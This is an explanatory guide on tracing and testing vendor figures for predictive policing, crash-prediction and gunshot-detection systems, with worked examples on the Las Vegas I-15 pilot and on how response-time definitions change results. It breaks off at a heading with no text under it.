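# Checking vendor claims about predictive policing and traffic-risk systems: response time, false alarms and cost savings

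## How predictive policing and crash-risk systems are meant to produce benefits

Place-based predictive policing software ranks small areas of a city and time windows by forecast crime, so that a police department can send patrols to the highest-ranked places. Crash-risk forecasting ranks road segments and time windows by forecast crashes, and a police force or highway agency uses the ranking to place patrols or warning signs. Private companies sell both kinds of system, mostly to public agencies, and advertise them with figures for faster response, fewer wasted trips, less crime and lower costs. A vendor figure is a number about a product's benefit that the seller computed, paid for or publishes as its own. Even a correct vendor figure can give a city council little evidence about whether anyone is safer, because it usually measures one step in a longer process.

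### What the systems take in and put out

Crime forecasting relies on a finding from criminology that crime clusters in a small number of places. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2025), the law professor Andrew Ferguson described three early designs. The first borrowed from the study of earthquakes, because a burglary raises the risk of more burglaries nearby soon afterwards, much as a tremor raises the risk of aftershocks. It used the type, time and place of past incidents to map 500-by-500-foot squares with elevated risk. The second added seasons, weekdays, holidays and sporting events to the crime records and produced colour-coded zones for patrol planning. The third, risk terrain modelling, looks at features of the physical surroundings, such as petrol stations that stay open late, and flags places where several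 such risks overlap.

The first design became PredPol, which the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, describes as once the most widely used predictive policing software in the United States. A competitor, HunchLab, worked more like the second. When the gunshot-detection company ShotSpotter bought HunchLab, its announcement (ShotSpotter, 2018) described a city divided into "250 square-meter" cells, with advice on when to patrol each cell, which crime to expect and what tactics to use. Taken literally, that is a square about 16 metres wide, smaller than many house plots. The company probably meant squares 250 metres wide, which have 250 times the area. The difference matters when judging accuracy, because a forecast for a whole neighbourhood is far easier to get right than one for a single building.

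ShotSpotter now trades as SoundThinking, and its current forecasting product is ResourceRouter. SoundThinking says the inputs include the time of day, the weather, upcoming events and the locations of liquor establishments, but not arrests or personal data. The software produces a set of patrol areas for each shift. An officer goes to one, and a timer in the software limits the visit, often to 15 minutes.

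Road systems draw on different data. According to Rekor (2021), which bought the early crash-prediction company Waycare, Waycare combined information from transport agencies' own equipment with feeds from connected cars, construction projects, vehicle fleets, weather services and public transit. Rekor listed crash prediction and incident identification as functions of the same product, but they do different jobs. Crash prediction concerns crashes that may happen later that day. Incident identification, or automatic incident detection, reports a crash that has just happened, so that an operator can send help before anybody phones.

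Gunshot detection also reports events rather than predicting them. SoundThinking's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes how its ShotSpotter system works. Outdoor microphones, typically 15 to 25 per square mile, pick up sharp, impulsive sounds. If three or more detect the same sound, software calculates its location from the time and angle at which it reached each one. A classifier discards sounds that are obviously not gunfire, a human reviewer listens to the rest, and the police receive an alert for any the reviewer confirms as gunfire.

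A detector can bring help sooner, but it cannot prevent the shooting or crash that set it off. A forecast can in principle prevent the event, because deployment (sending officers, a vehicle or a road crew to a place the system flagged) comes before anything has happened. This also makes a wrong forecast harder to recognize than a false alert. Officers who follow a gunshot alert and find no trace of a shooting have some reason to suspect a false alarm, but after a quiet 15 minutes in a forecast burglary zone, they cannot tell whether the forecast was wrong or their presence kept a burglar away.

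### From data to outcome

A forecast is useful only if several steps succeed in order. The software uses data to produce a forecast, and the highest-ranked places become alarms. The agency then sends people to those places, and what they do there reduces the number of crimes or crashes. Each step produces its own numbers, and a vendor can quote any of them.

| Link | A figure for burglary patrols | A figure for crash patrols |
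|---|---|---|
| Data | Past burglary reports the software draws on | Vehicles and road sensors supplying data |
| Forecast | Share of burglaries that fell in top-ranked blocks | Share of crashes that fell on top-ranked segments |
| Alarm | Blocks flagged per shift | Segments flagged per day |
| Deployment | Minutes officers spent in flagged blocks | Share of flagged periods with a patrol present |
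| Action on the scene | Residents spoken to, people stopped | Speeding drivers stopped, warning signs lit |
| Outcome | Burglaries, against the number expected without the system | Crashes, against the number expected without the system |

Only the last row is a benefit to the public. The rows above it are conditions for one.

Early work on shootings in Philadelphia shows that a sound forecast may not prevent crime if the police can't act on it. Jerry Ratcliffe, a criminologist at Temple University, told the National Academies workshop that in the two weeks after a shooting, another one within 400 feet was 33% more likely than expected. A company could truthfully advertise that pattern as predictive power. Yet the project did not prevent repeat shootings, mainly, Ratcliffe said, because the police had too few resources to act on the information.

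Detection systems can speed up police response but fail at a later step. The National Institute of Justice, the research agency of the US Justice Department, reports that ShotSpotter brought police to gunfire faster in Chicago and Kansas City, but the areas that had it showed no improvement over comparison areas in solving cases or reducing the number of people shot.

For crashes, some invented numbers show how quickly a good figure can shrink. Suppose a county would have 20 crashes a week without any system, and the software flags the right road and hour for 10 of them. The seller can say that it predicts half of all crashes. The highway patrol has enough cars to cover a quarter of the flagged periods, so, if it picks among them at random, a patrol is in place for 2.5 of those 10 crashes. Suppose that a visible patrol car prevents one crash in five, because many crashes come from ice, fatigue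 or a burst tyre, which a parked car does little about. The system then prevents half a crash a week:

20 × 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.5

That is 2.5% of the county's crashes, although the software "predicts 50%" of them. The county might prevent more crashes by sending its cars out during the riskiest of the flagged periods, or by choosing a response that works on more kinds of crash. Doubling the number of patrols would help as much as doubling the share of crashes prevented per patrol. A better forecast could at most double the benefit, since the current one already catches half of the crashes.

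Research on crime forecasting has concentrated on the predictions rather than their effect on crime. Youngsub Lee of University College London and colleagues found 161 studies of place-based prediction that reported numerical results. Lee told the National Academies workshop that 155 of them ran algorithms on past data. Most of those produced a prediction rate and did not consider whether any police action could reduce crime. A buyer who asks for evidence is therefore likely to receive evidence about forecasts, which does not show that using the system reduces crime.

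### Compared with what?

Nobody can observe one number in the table's outcome row, the number of crimes or crashes that would have occurred without the system. Suppose a commuter installs a new navigation app in early July, and the drive to work drops from 40 minutes to 30. To credit the app with ten minutes, the commuter would have to know how long the same July drive would have taken without it. That unobserved alternative, the same place and period without the product, is the counterfactual. But schools closed for the summer that same week, and the roads emptied. The holiday is a confounder, something other than the app that changes the driving time and coincides with the app's use. The commuter can estimate the counterfactual from a neighbour who drives the same route without the app. If the neighbour's trip also fell, from 40 minutes to 31, the app probably accounts for about one minute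 of the ten.

Police departments have their own confounders, such as a new chief, a change in staffing or a citywide fall in crime. Sales material also tends to be vague about what would happen without the software. A city that does not buy it still has patrols, and a sergeant still sends extra cars to the corners that seem to need them. "The comparison point is not no policing," as Ratcliffe put it at the National Academies workshop. Ratcliffe meant this as a defence of the software, since the older method relied on opaque hunches and had its own biases. But it also means that vendors have to show that the software works better than the sergeant's judgment. The R Street Institute observes that where place-based prediction has worked, it has largely done what ordinary hot-spot policing does, so it is hard to say what the algorithm adds to a well-drawn pin map.

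Claims about accuracy have the same gap. *Predictive Policing Systems*, a product inventory by the US research group Upturn, describes an unnamed seller that claims to "predict more than twice as much crime" in every city it had examined, but doesn't disclose what it compared its software with. The comparison matters because crime clusters so heavily that predicting twice as much as a random choice of blocks would be a poor result, while predicting twice as much as the department's own analysts would be a remarkable one.

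### Four kinds of claim

Sellers and agencies make claims of four broad kinds, and each belongs to a different part of the chain.

Faster response is the most commonly claimed benefit of systems that handle live events. In November 2026 a Gulf News reporter watched Dubai Police demonstrate a mapping platform that plots emergency reports, recommends routes and suggests where to station patrols. Ali wrote in *Dubai Police's AI maps track emergencies and guide patrols in real time* that the platform helps officers cut response times and supports the force's three-minute target. That target does not measure how much the platform changed response times. SoundThinking makes a narrower claim for ShotSpotter, that alerts typically go out within about 45 seconds. This covers only the alert, not the dispatcher's decision or the drive that follows. The company's annual report also gives two starting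 points for this interval, the gunfire in one passage and "the report of the gunfire incident" in another.

On false alarms, SoundThinking currently says that trained reviewers, on duty around the clock, "screen and confirm actual gunfire incidents" before the police hear of them. This claim does not include a false-alarm rate. To judge the screening, a city would need to know both the share of alerts with no matching shooting and the share of real shootings that the system caught, because reviewers can lower the first by rejecting more sounds, even if some of those are gunfire. The company lists "real or perceived" false alerts among the risks to its business.

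Claims that a system reduces crime or crashes need the strongest evidence because they are about outcomes. SoundThinking's *East Chicago* (2025), a customer success story, credits ResourceRouter with contributing to the Indiana city's progress against crime. It calls the software "among the most impactful initiatives", which implies that the city had other initiatives under way at the time. SoundThinking's *Smarter Patrolling Starts Here*, a webinar summary, reports that overall crime in Rocky Mount, North Carolina, has fallen by 25%, violent crime by 14% and property crime by 37% since the city adopted ResourceRouter.

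If overall crime means violent plus property crime, those three percentages are consistent only if violent offences made up about half of the total at the start. That is hard to reconcile with the company's remark that property crime is the community's most frequent problem. Perhaps "overall" includes other offences that fell less, or the three figures cover different periods. Either explanation could be legitimate, but a reader needs to know which applies before using the 25% figure.

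Cost claims are often the vaguest. SoundThinking tells investors that ResourceRouter helps agencies make patrol, "their largest cost center", more efficient and effective, but gives no dollar figure. In an older release, SoundThinking (2024) claimed "up to 80% time savings" each week for crime analysts. That is a best case, and it applies only to the people who draw up the patrol plans, whose hours cost much less than the patrols themselves.

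### What became of the early products

Some of these products have changed names or owners. PredPol, later renamed Geolitica, grew out of a collaboration around 2010 between the Los Angeles police and the University of California, Los Angeles. The EFF, a digital-rights group, counted around 38 cities using it in 2021, although Los Angeles had dropped it the year before. In August 2023 SoundThinking's chief executive, Ralph Clark, told investors that the company was negotiating to buy parts of Geolitica and had already hired its engineering team, according to a WIRED report quoted in Techdirt's *ShotSpotter Looking To Compound Bad Cop Tech Ideas By Acquiring Predictive Policing* (2023). Geolitica's customers were to move to SoundThinking's own patrol software, and the R Street Institute confirms that SoundThinking absorbed them.

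HunchLab has the same owner. Azavea, a Philadelphia software firm, sold it to ShotSpotter in October 2018. ShotSpotter renamed it ShotSpotter Missions and then ShotSpotter Connect, according to the Atlas of Surveillance's *Savannah Police Department* entry. In April 2023 Connect became ResourceRouter and the company became SoundThinking, according to *What is ResourceRouter?* in Worcester Sucks, a local newsletter in Massachusetts. The newsletter calls ResourceRouter a repackaging of HunchLab and PredPol. SoundThinking says it differs from "traditional predictive policing" because it avoids arrest data. The two descriptions conflict less than they seem to, because according to Ferguson the early earthquake-style tool did not use arrest data either.

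Among traffic-risk vendors, Rekor completed its purchase of Waycare in August 2021 for about $61 million in cash and shares. Rekor's technology now also powers PlateRanger, a licence-plate reader that SoundThinking sells to police.

Because of these changes, a 2015 trial of PredPol, whether its results were good or bad, does not show whether ResourceRouter works in 2026. Before applying any study to a product now on sale, a buyer has to ask the seller which model the researchers tested and how much of it remains in the current version.

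## Tracing a published figure to its source

Some of the figures in sales material come from a test of the product on sale. Others come from a consultancy's forecast or a news story, and may have nothing to do with the product. Before judging a figure, a reader should follow it back to whoever first worked it out and settle five points:

- Who computed the number, and do they have a stake in the result?
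- What data did they use? Dispatch records and crash reports are better evidence than officials' impressions.
- Which place and which dates do the data cover?
- What did they compare the result with?
- Did they measure the result or model it? A measured figure counts things that happened. A modelled figure is a calculation of what would happen under certain assumptions, and it is only as good as those assumptions.

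To trace a figure, a reader opens the source the seller cites, then whatever that source cites, and continues until reaching a report of original data or an original calculation. Comparing the wording at each step can show whether a paraphrase has changed what the number refers to. Websites that all trace back to the same calculation count as a single piece of evidence.

### The 20–35% cut in response times

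Octave, which sells software to public safety agencies, has an undated web page titled *Real-world examples of AI for law enforcement’s impact on public safety operations*. The page credits Deloitte, the consulting and accounting firm, with a study which found that "smart technologies such as AI" could cut crime by 30–40% and emergency response times by 20–35%. Because the title has the phrase "real-world examples" and the opening lines include "measurable improvements", a hurried reader could easily mistake the percentages for results that a police force has achieved.

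The wording matches a sentence in Deloitte's *Surveillance and Predictive Policing Through AI*, which credits "a recent study". The footnote there cites a 2018 Deloitte article, *Emerging tech that can make smart cities safer*, by Sloly, who was a partner in the firm and a former deputy chief of the Toronto police. That article gave the same two ranges but referred only to "smart technologies". Its source for the ranges was a short June 2018 news item in Smart Cities Dive, an online publication. The item summarized a new report, *Smart cities* (2018), by the McKinsey Global Institute, the research arm of the consulting firm McKinsey. That report is the original source, because McKinsey's researchers produced the estimates themselves.

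In the table, each row after the first draws on the row above it.

| Publication | Technology | Crime | Emergency response |
|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey Global Institute, 2018 | Dozens of digital applications | Assault, robbery, burglary and car theft could fall by 30–40% | Times could fall by 20–35% |
| Smart Cities Dive, June 2018 | Smart city technology | Smart cities can reduce crime by 30–40% | Can be 20–35% quicker |
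| Sloly, 2018 | "Smart technologies" | Crime could fall by 30–40% | Could be 20–35% faster |
| Deloitte, 2021 or later | "Smart technologies such as AI" | Crime could fall by 30–40% | Times could fall by 20–35% |
| Octave, undated | "Smart technologies such as AI" | Crime could fall by 30–40% | Times could fall by 20–35% |

The numbers stayed the same through four retellings, but their meaning changed. McKinsey's crime estimate covered four types of offence, which became just "crime" in the news item. Deloitte added the words "such as AI" about three years after the original report. McKinsey meant a much wider range of tools. For crime, it listed real-time crime maps, predictive policing, gunshot detection, smart surveillance and home security systems. For response times, it listed systems that improve call centres and field operations, together with traffic-signal pre-emption, which clears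 the way for emergency vehicles at junctions. A city can install pre-emption without AI, and it has nothing to do with forecasting crime.

Both ranges are modelled. McKinsey Global Institute presented them as potential effects. It introduced its public safety estimates by supposing that a city uses a range of applications "to their maximum effect", and noted that the same applications perform differently from city to city, depending on existing infrastructure and starting points. Octave's page includes the word "could" but omits both qualifications. Maximum effect is a demanding assumption. In the same paragraph as the two ranges, Deloitte cites a 2021 survey in which only 8% of cities used data-driven policing.

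The range of 20–35% appears to run from cities that already respond quickly to cities that respond very slowly, rather than being a margin of error that applies to any city. In McKinsey's examples, a city that responds in eight minutes could save almost two minutes, and a city that takes 50 minutes could save more than 17. These savings are close to 20% of eight minutes, which is 1.6, and 35% of 50 minutes, which is 17.5. The bottom of the range is therefore the better guide for a police department with an eight-minute average, and even that assumes it adopts the whole collection of tools.

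Copying can also introduce errors into figures. Sloly's *Safe, smart cities*, the next article in the same series, cites the same news item but gives the improvement in response times as 30–35%. Anyone relying on that article would tell a city with an eight-minute average response time to expect a saving of at least 2.4 minutes instead of 1.6.

Deloitte's page has a second suspect crime figure. It credits CrimeRadar, a crime-forecasting app developed for Rio de Janeiro in 2016, with helping to reduce crime in the region by 30–40%. The range is the same as McKinsey's, but Deloitte presents it as a reduction that has already happened. The three articles Deloitte cites on Rio date from 2016 and 2017, so they can't have taken the range from McKinsey's 2018 report, and their writers had little time to observe a fall of that size. The match may be a coincidence, or Deloitte may have mixed up two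 sets of notes. A reader who wants to use the figure should first find it in one of the three articles.

The 20–35% range is very weak evidence about a particular product. It is McKinsey's 2018 estimate of what a broad programme of city technology might achieve. McKinsey did not test Octave's software, and Octave does not suggest that it did.

### A figure without a reference

Some vendor pages give too little information to trace a figure to its source. M2SYS, another seller of law enforcement software, claims in its December 2025 blog post *Integrating AI with Real-Time Police Analytics for Law Enforcement Efficiency* that agencies using AI analytics cut response times by 25%. It attributes the figure to "a 2023 study by the International Association of Chiefs of Police" but gives no title, author or link for the study. The post also mentions a 15% fall in crime in parts of New York City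 and a 40% cut in false positives in London, again without references. The links in its text lead to other M2SYS pages.

The association is a well-known professional body, which makes the claim sound more solid than it is. Without a title, a reader cannot find out how many agencies took part, which kinds of call the study covered, or whether anybody checked dispatch records. It makes sense to ask the company for the document and a page number, and to ask the association whether it published such a study. The study may well exist, but until one of them produces it, the 25% should not influence a purchasing decision.

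### The Las Vegas crash pilot

Waycare, a crash-prediction company that Rekor later bought, reported a measured result in November 2018. It said its software had reduced primary crashes by 17% along part of Interstate 15 in Las Vegas. (A primary crash is one that did not result from an earlier crash. If a driver then runs into the queue, that is a secondary crash.) The company worked with the Regional Transportation Commission of Southern Nevada, the Nevada Highway Patrol and the state's transportation department. When the software rated a stretch of road as high-risk, the agencies put warnings on electronic message boards and stationed patrol cars there with their lights flashing.

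Frost (2018) soon repeated the announcement's 17% figure in a trade magazine article, *Transportation agencies and Waycare partner to reduce crashes on high-risk roads*. The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Las Vegas uses artificial intelligence to reduce I-15 crashes* also repeated it, called the pilot "yearlong" and added that the results covered a northbound portion of the road between Charleston Boulevard and Russell Road. Neither article gave the number of crashes.

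The counts appear in a study for Florida's transportation department, which was considering crash prediction for its own roads. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Application of Dynamic Crash Prediction Methodologies*, looked at 11 potential vendors and found only one, Waycare, with a system ready to use. In an appendix on Las Vegas they list 57 primary crashes in the 92 days from May to July 2018, before the system went live, and 15 crashes in 29 days of August and September, when it was running. The 17% follows from these numbers:

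57 ÷ 92 = 0.62 crashes a day before

15 ÷ 29 = 0.52 crashes a day after

Without rounding, the fall is 16.5%. At the earlier rate, there would have been about 18 crashes in those 29 days, so the advertised reduction amounts to three crashes.

Crash counts can vary by that much by chance. If crashes happen independently at a steady rate of 18 per 29 days, the standard Poisson calculation gives a nearly three in ten chance of 15 or fewer in any 29-day period. The result is compatible with a system that prevents one crash in six and with one that does nothing, and the test was too short to tell which.

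The counts also help explain the disagreement over the pilot's length. Wang and colleagues describe a first stage that ran from September 2017 to September 2018, but most of it was spent collecting data and adapting the software, and the live test took up only the last two months. "Yearlong" is therefore a fair description of the project, but it is misleading about how long the live test lasted. Elsewhere the Florida researchers call it a three-month pilot, which may refer to the 92-day baseline. They do not explain why the "after" period has 29 days when August and September together have 61. If Waycare or the agencies chose those days, for instance because patrols were available, a buyer needs to know how they chose them.

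The Florida account also contains errors. It places the Nevada pilot on US-95 in one passage, on I-95 in another and on I-15 in a caption. The announcement and press reports both give I-15, and I-95 is on the east coast. Even a careful secondary source can get details wrong, which is another reason to ask for the original records.

#### Three versions of faster detection

Waycare's software also detects crashes that have already happened, and the published figures for this differ more widely. In the 2018 announcement, the head of the Regional Transportation Commission said the agencies were identifying crashes "up to 12 minutes faster". Waycare's *Nevada Highway Patrol achieves 9-minute faster incident identification and improved interagency response*, a customer case study, reports an average gain of 9 minutes. Wang and colleagues report a 12% improvement in the highway patrol's response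 time, citing an estimate by patrol officials.

"Up to 12 minutes" describes the best case, and a single crash would be enough to make it true. An average of 9 minutes is a much stronger claim. Both figures can be correct only if most of the gains were close to the maximum or if the figures cover different periods. Different periods are quite possible, because the patrol kept using the system after the pilot.

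The 12% is harder to trace. If detecting a crash 9 minutes sooner had shortened the whole response by 12%, that response must previously have taken 75 minutes, which seems far too long for a city motorway. Perhaps the patrol measures its response from the moment it learns of a crash, so the 12% doesn't include the gain from earlier detection. Or somebody may have turned 12 minutes into 12% by mistake. A state spokesman quoted in AASHTO Journal's *Predictive Technology Helps Reduce Crashes on I-15 Corridor in Las Vegas* conflated response time with detection time, saying that the technology helped to "reduce response times, identifying crashes up to 12 minutes earlier".

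Patrol officials also estimated a 23% reduction in secondary crashes. The live test recorded only 15 primary crashes, so there were probably very few secondary ones to count. Just before giving the estimate, Wang and colleagues note that the risk of a secondary crash rises by more than 2.5% for every minute that a lane stays blocked. At 2.5% per minute, the nine minutes saved come to 22.5%. This may be a coincidence, but the officials may have calculated the 23% from the time saved rather than from counts of secondary crashes. A buyer could check by asking for the two secondary-crash counts being compared.

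#### Drivers who slowed down

The denominator of another of the pilot's figures changed as the figure was repeated. According to Waycare, 91% of drivers travelling above 65 miles per hour slowed to below 65 where the agencies had taken preventive measures. In the Florida researchers' summary this became 91% of drivers, with no mention of their initial speed. In the case study it became 91% of "speeding drivers", although Wang and colleagues give the speed limit on that stretch as 70, in which case someone driving at 68 was not speeding. Whichever version is right, the figure mostly shows that people brake when they see a police car with flashing lights, and it is weak evidence that the software sent the car to the right place.

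#### Who vouches for the 17%

The 17% figure has now appeared in a newspaper, two transport publications and a report for the Florida state government. An agency that cites the Florida report is still relying on Waycare's own results. In their comparison of vendors, Wang and colleagues attributed the figure to the pilot, and stated that Waycare had reported the results and that "no independent third-party evaluation was found". They judged the crash reduction "not very accurate and reliable" because the pilot was so short. The Nevada agencies put their names to the announcement, which suggests they were satisfied with the product, but they were partners in the project and their endorsement is not a separate count. The Florida team later tested Waycare's forecasts offline, but that test measured accuracy and could not show whether the system prevents crashes.

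The 17% is better evidence than the 20–35% because it is based on actual crashes on an actual road, and a buyer can see how weak it is. Waycare's announcement referred readers to a full report on the company's website. A buyer today would have to request the report from Rekor, along with the dates of the 29 days and the crash records for both periods.

### Restating a claim so that it can be wrong

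Once a reader has settled the five points, they should fit into a single sentence:

*In [place], from [date] to [date], [what was counted] came to [number] with [product and version] in use, against [number] in [comparison], according to [who counted, and from which records].*

For the Las Vegas pilot, Waycare reported 15 primary crashes on northbound Interstate 15 between Russell Road and Charleston Boulevard over 29 days in August and September 2018, when its system was in use. It reported 57 over the 92 days from May to July. Anyone with access to Nevada's crash reports could check those counts and might find them false. "Reduced crashes by 17 percent" can't be checked this way because it leaves out the dates and the counts.

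M2SYS's claim fills none of the blanks, because the company reports a 25% cut without giving either of the two numbers it compared. McKinsey's estimate cannot fill them either, because it describes what might happen in a city that adopts the technology. A council can still turn that estimate into a testable forecast before signing a contract. For example, the forecast could be that from January to December 2027, the average time from emergency call to first arrival will be at least 20% lower in the city's districts that use the product than in comparable districts that don't, according to the city's dispatch records. The council can then ask a seller who quotes McKinsey's 20–35% range whether it expects that forecast to come true.

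## Defining and measuring response time

Even a specific target, such as a 20% cut in the average time from emergency call to first arrival, can be measured in more than one way. A vendor and a council could get different results from the same dispatch records if they start timing at different moments, count different calls or use different kinds of average. They should agree on these choices before either sees any results.

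### The timeline of a call

Police dispatchers use computer-aided dispatch software, which records the time of each step in handling a call. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Chicago Police Department 911 Response Time Data Collection and Reporting* (2023) lists these timestamps and who creates them. Other cities use different names for much the same steps. The table adds two earlier moments, the event and its detection, which dispatch records often lack.

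| Moment | Where the time comes from | What could bring it forward |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Often unknown; gunshot sensors can estimate it | Nothing |
| Detection | A witness notices, or a sensor picks up a signal | A detector |
| Call answered | The phone system | More call takers; a detector's alert skips this step |
| Record created | The call taker opens an incident in the software | A detector |
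| Unit assigned | The dispatcher sends a unit | A dispatch tool, or more free officers |
| Unit en route | The officer presses a button | Little, apart from prompt officers |
| Arrival | The officer presses a button, or GPS logs it | A forecast that puts cars nearby; a dispatch tool that finds the nearest car |
| Scene cleared | The officer or dispatcher closes the job | Quicker work on the scene, which frees the car for the next call |

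Call-to-dispatch time runs from when the record is created to when a unit is assigned. Call-to-arrival time starts at the same moment and ends when the first unit arrives.

How much a product can help depends on which step takes longest. The Oakland City Auditor's *Inadequate 9-1-1 Staffing and Outdated Beat Boundaries…* (2025), an audit of police response times, gives medians for 2022. A Priority 1 call, which involves an immediate threat to life, took two minutes to assign and seven to reach. A Priority 2 call, such as a disturbance or a stolen vehicle, took about 126 minutes to assign, mainly because callers had to wait for an officer to become free, and nine to reach. If forecasting software placed patrols well enough to halve every drive, it would cut response time by 39% for a Priority 1 call but only 3% for a Priority 2 call.

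Earlier detection does not always bring earlier arrival, and the usual measure, call-to-arrival time, can hide the difference because it starts only when the call record is opened. Suppose someone fires a gun. A neighbour phones, a call taker opens a record two and a half minutes after the shot, and an officer arrives eight minutes after that. A detector would have opened the record 90 seconds sooner. If a car is free, the officer also arrives 90 seconds sooner, but the call-to-arrival time is still eight minutes. If every car is busy until the same moment as before, the officer arrives no earlier, and the call-to-arrival time rises to nine and a half minutes although nobody waited longer. A fair comparison has to measure from the gunshot, both with and without the detector.

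### Where the clock starts and stops

A caller's wait begins when the phone starts ringing. In Portland, Oregon, the average wait for an answer fell from 77 seconds in July 2022 to 18 seconds in January 2026, according to Willamette Week's *The City's Dispatch Bureau Dramatically Reduces 911 Call Wait Times Since 2022* (2026). The dispatch bureau had spent those years recruiting. Response time measured from the first ring would include this gain of almost a minute, but response time measured from when the call taker creates the record would not. A company that had installed dispatch software there during the same period could have measured from the first ring and credited its software with the results of the hiring.

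If the clock starts too late, the response time leaves out earlier delays. In 2023, the Chicago Office of Inspector General reported that the city's public dashboard measured only the time from dispatch to arrival. If a caller waited an hour for a car to become free and the car then took ten minutes to arrive, the dashboard would show a ten-minute response.

Vendors sometimes use "response time" for several different intervals. SoundThinking's *Evaluating Gunshot Detection Technology Impact Requires the Right Measures*, a 2026 article by its chief executive, has a table of "response time" findings about ShotSpotter. One is the 93 seconds by which alerts preceded the first 911 call, another is the time taken to dispatch officers, and a third is the time from call to arrival. Because these are different intervals, a reader can't average or rank them. Elsewhere in the article, the company describes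 the response time for some shooting victims as "zero minutes from the trigger pull to the sensor alert", an interval that ends before any officer has heard about the shooting.

Response time also depends on which arrival is counted. If one car reaches a burglary after six minutes and a second after twelve, the first-arrival time is six minutes and the average across units is nine. A department that stopped sending the second car would lower the average without reaching anyone sooner. The way calls about the same event are recorded also affects the result. Suppose three people report a crash, at zero, two and five minutes, and an officer arrives at eight. The response time is eight minutes if measured from the first call, but the average is 5.7 minutes if each call has its own record.

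Drones have made it less clear what counts as an arrival. Some police departments now station them around a city and launch them remotely when a call comes in. Police1's *Calif. police announce expansion of DFR system* (2026) reports that a pilot in Oceanside "reduced response times for top priority calls by half". To compare that figure with others, a reader needs to know whether response time was measured to the drone's arrival or the officer's. In the FAA's *Drone Debrief*, a former police officer from Pearland, Texas, says that drones beat officers to the scene by three to six minutes. A study of Montgomery County, Maryland, by a University of South Carolina criminologist found that drones often arrived before a patrol had been dispatched.

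A drone's early view of a scene can be valuable, but a drone can't stop bleeding or make an arrest. Using drones also means that some calls have no officer arrival time. Skydio's *Drone as First Responder in Action*, a vendor page, reports that a drone arrived first in 77% of cases in Lakewood and that police cleared 38% of those calls without sending a patrol. Counting the drone's arrival as the response lowers the average response time, while leaving out calls that no officer attended changes which calls the average covers. An agency should report the times of the first camera view and the first officer's arrival separately, along with the number of calls that only a drone attended.

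### Which calls count, and which average

The San José City Auditor's *Police Staffing, Expenditures, and Workload Follow-Up Report* (2026) shows how much these choices can change a result. All its figures come from the same year of calls, July 2024 to June 2025.

| Method | Priority 1 (minutes) | Priority 2 (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, all calls by their initial priority | 8.1 | 27.8 |
| Mean, leaving out calls whose priority changed | 7.0 | 23.9 |
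| Median, leaving out calls whose priority changed | 6.2 | 14.0 |

Moving from the first row to the last cuts the Priority 1 figure by 23% and halves the Priority 2 figure, even though officers responded no faster. The 23% drop would meet a vendor's promise of a 20–35% improvement.

Much of the difference comes from reclassification. Over 20% of San José's Priority 1 calls moved to a lower priority during the response, and these took 11.8 minutes on average. The auditor recommended leaving them out, using medians, or both. Leaving them out makes sense if officers slowed down because they learned the call was less urgent. But staff also have more time to downgrade a call that waits longer, so the rule may remove some calls partly because they were slow. The safest course is to publish the result with and without these calls. When a University of Chicago analysis excluded gunshot calls because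 staff could reclassify them later, SoundThinking replied that the researchers should have run it with and without those calls. A buyer can ask the company to do the same with its own figures.

Priority labels mean different things in different cities. Chicago's call takers choose from more than 350 event types, and the top dispatch class for calls from the public includes "suspicious person". Oakland reserves Priority 1 for immediate threats to life, so a reader would learn little about the two cities' police by comparing their Priority 1 times.

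Calls that officers start themselves should be measured separately, because the officer is already there. San José gives them their own priority classes, and they make up about a third of all its calls. If a department with the same mix recorded them as zero-minute responses and included them in its average, that average would fall by about a third. This matters particularly for forecasting software, because it sends officers to places where they may stop more people and so create more of these records.

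Cancelled calls can also make average response times look better than they are. In Oakland, 19% of incidents in the four main priority classes were cancelled in 2022. The Oakland City Auditor found that Priority 2 calls that were cancelled, or where officers found nobody, had a median response time 2.2 hours longer than those that ended in an arrest. The auditor warns that this does not prove that delay caused the cancellations, since the types of call also differed. Still, if some people give up after a long wait, their calls have no arrival time, so the average leaves out some of the worst service.

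A few very long waits can dominate a mean while barely changing the median. If officers reach nine calls in 5 minutes each and a tenth in 55, the mean is 10 minutes and the median is 5. If the tenth call had taken 15 minutes, the mean would be 40% lower, at 6 minutes, and the median would still be 5. Neither number alone describes the service, so it helps to have the 90th percentile, the time within which officers reach 90% of calls, which shows how long the slower responses take. A simpler alternative is the share of calls that officers reach within a set limit. On its dashboard, the City of Sparks, Nevada, lists its average Priority 1 response time of 6.2 minutes in 2026 as on target, because the target is under eight minutes. The dashboard also shows that officers reached only 73.7% of those calls within eight minutes.

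### When the mix of calls changes

A fall in the number of calls can shorten police response times without any new technology. In Houston, the average response time for top-priority calls fell from 6.2 minutes in 2024 to 6.0 in 2025, after the city raised officers' pay and moved staff into patrol. But the number of top-priority calls also fell, by 16.8%. Andrew Wheeler, a data scientist who has worked with police on response times, told the Houston Chronicle (*Houston Police Response to Top Priority Calls Improves Slightly*, 2026) that the improvement was probably "entirely attributable to reduced number of calls".

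The average response time can fall when the mix of calls changes, even if nobody gets help sooner. In the invented example below, a city installs a dispatch tool in the same month that it starts taking minor reports online. The response time for each class of call is close to Houston's 2025 average and stays the same throughout.

| Call type | Minutes, before and after | Calls before | Calls after |
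|---|---|---|---|
| Priority 1 | 6 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Priority 2 | 11 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Priority 3 | 65 | 6,000 | 4,000 |
| Total calls | | 10,000 | 8,000 |

Before: (1,000 × 6 + 3,000 × 11 + 6,000 × 65) ÷ 10,000 = 42.9 minutes

After: (1,000 × 6 + 3,000 × 11 + 4,000 × 65) ÷ 8,000 = 37.4 minutes

The average falls by 13%, although the police don't answer any type of call faster. If responses to every type had become 5% slower, the average would still have dropped to 39.2 minutes, which the vendor could have advertised as a 9% improvement.

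An analyst can correct for changes in the mix of calls by weighting the new response time for each type of call by the old number of calls of that type. In the example, this again gives an average of 42.9 minutes, so there was no improvement. If every type had become 5% slower, the average would be 45.0 minutes. The analyst should also do this within each priority class, because a class can contain both shootings and reports of suspicious persons.

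A gunshot detector can lower a city's average response time just by adding urgent alerts to the mix of calls. Chicago gave ShotSpotter alerts the same priority as the most urgent 911 calls. If the invented city kept its original 10,000 calls and added 1,000 alerts, each answered in six minutes, its overall average would fall from 42.9 to 39.5 minutes, even though no caller would have waited any less.

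### Missing arrival times

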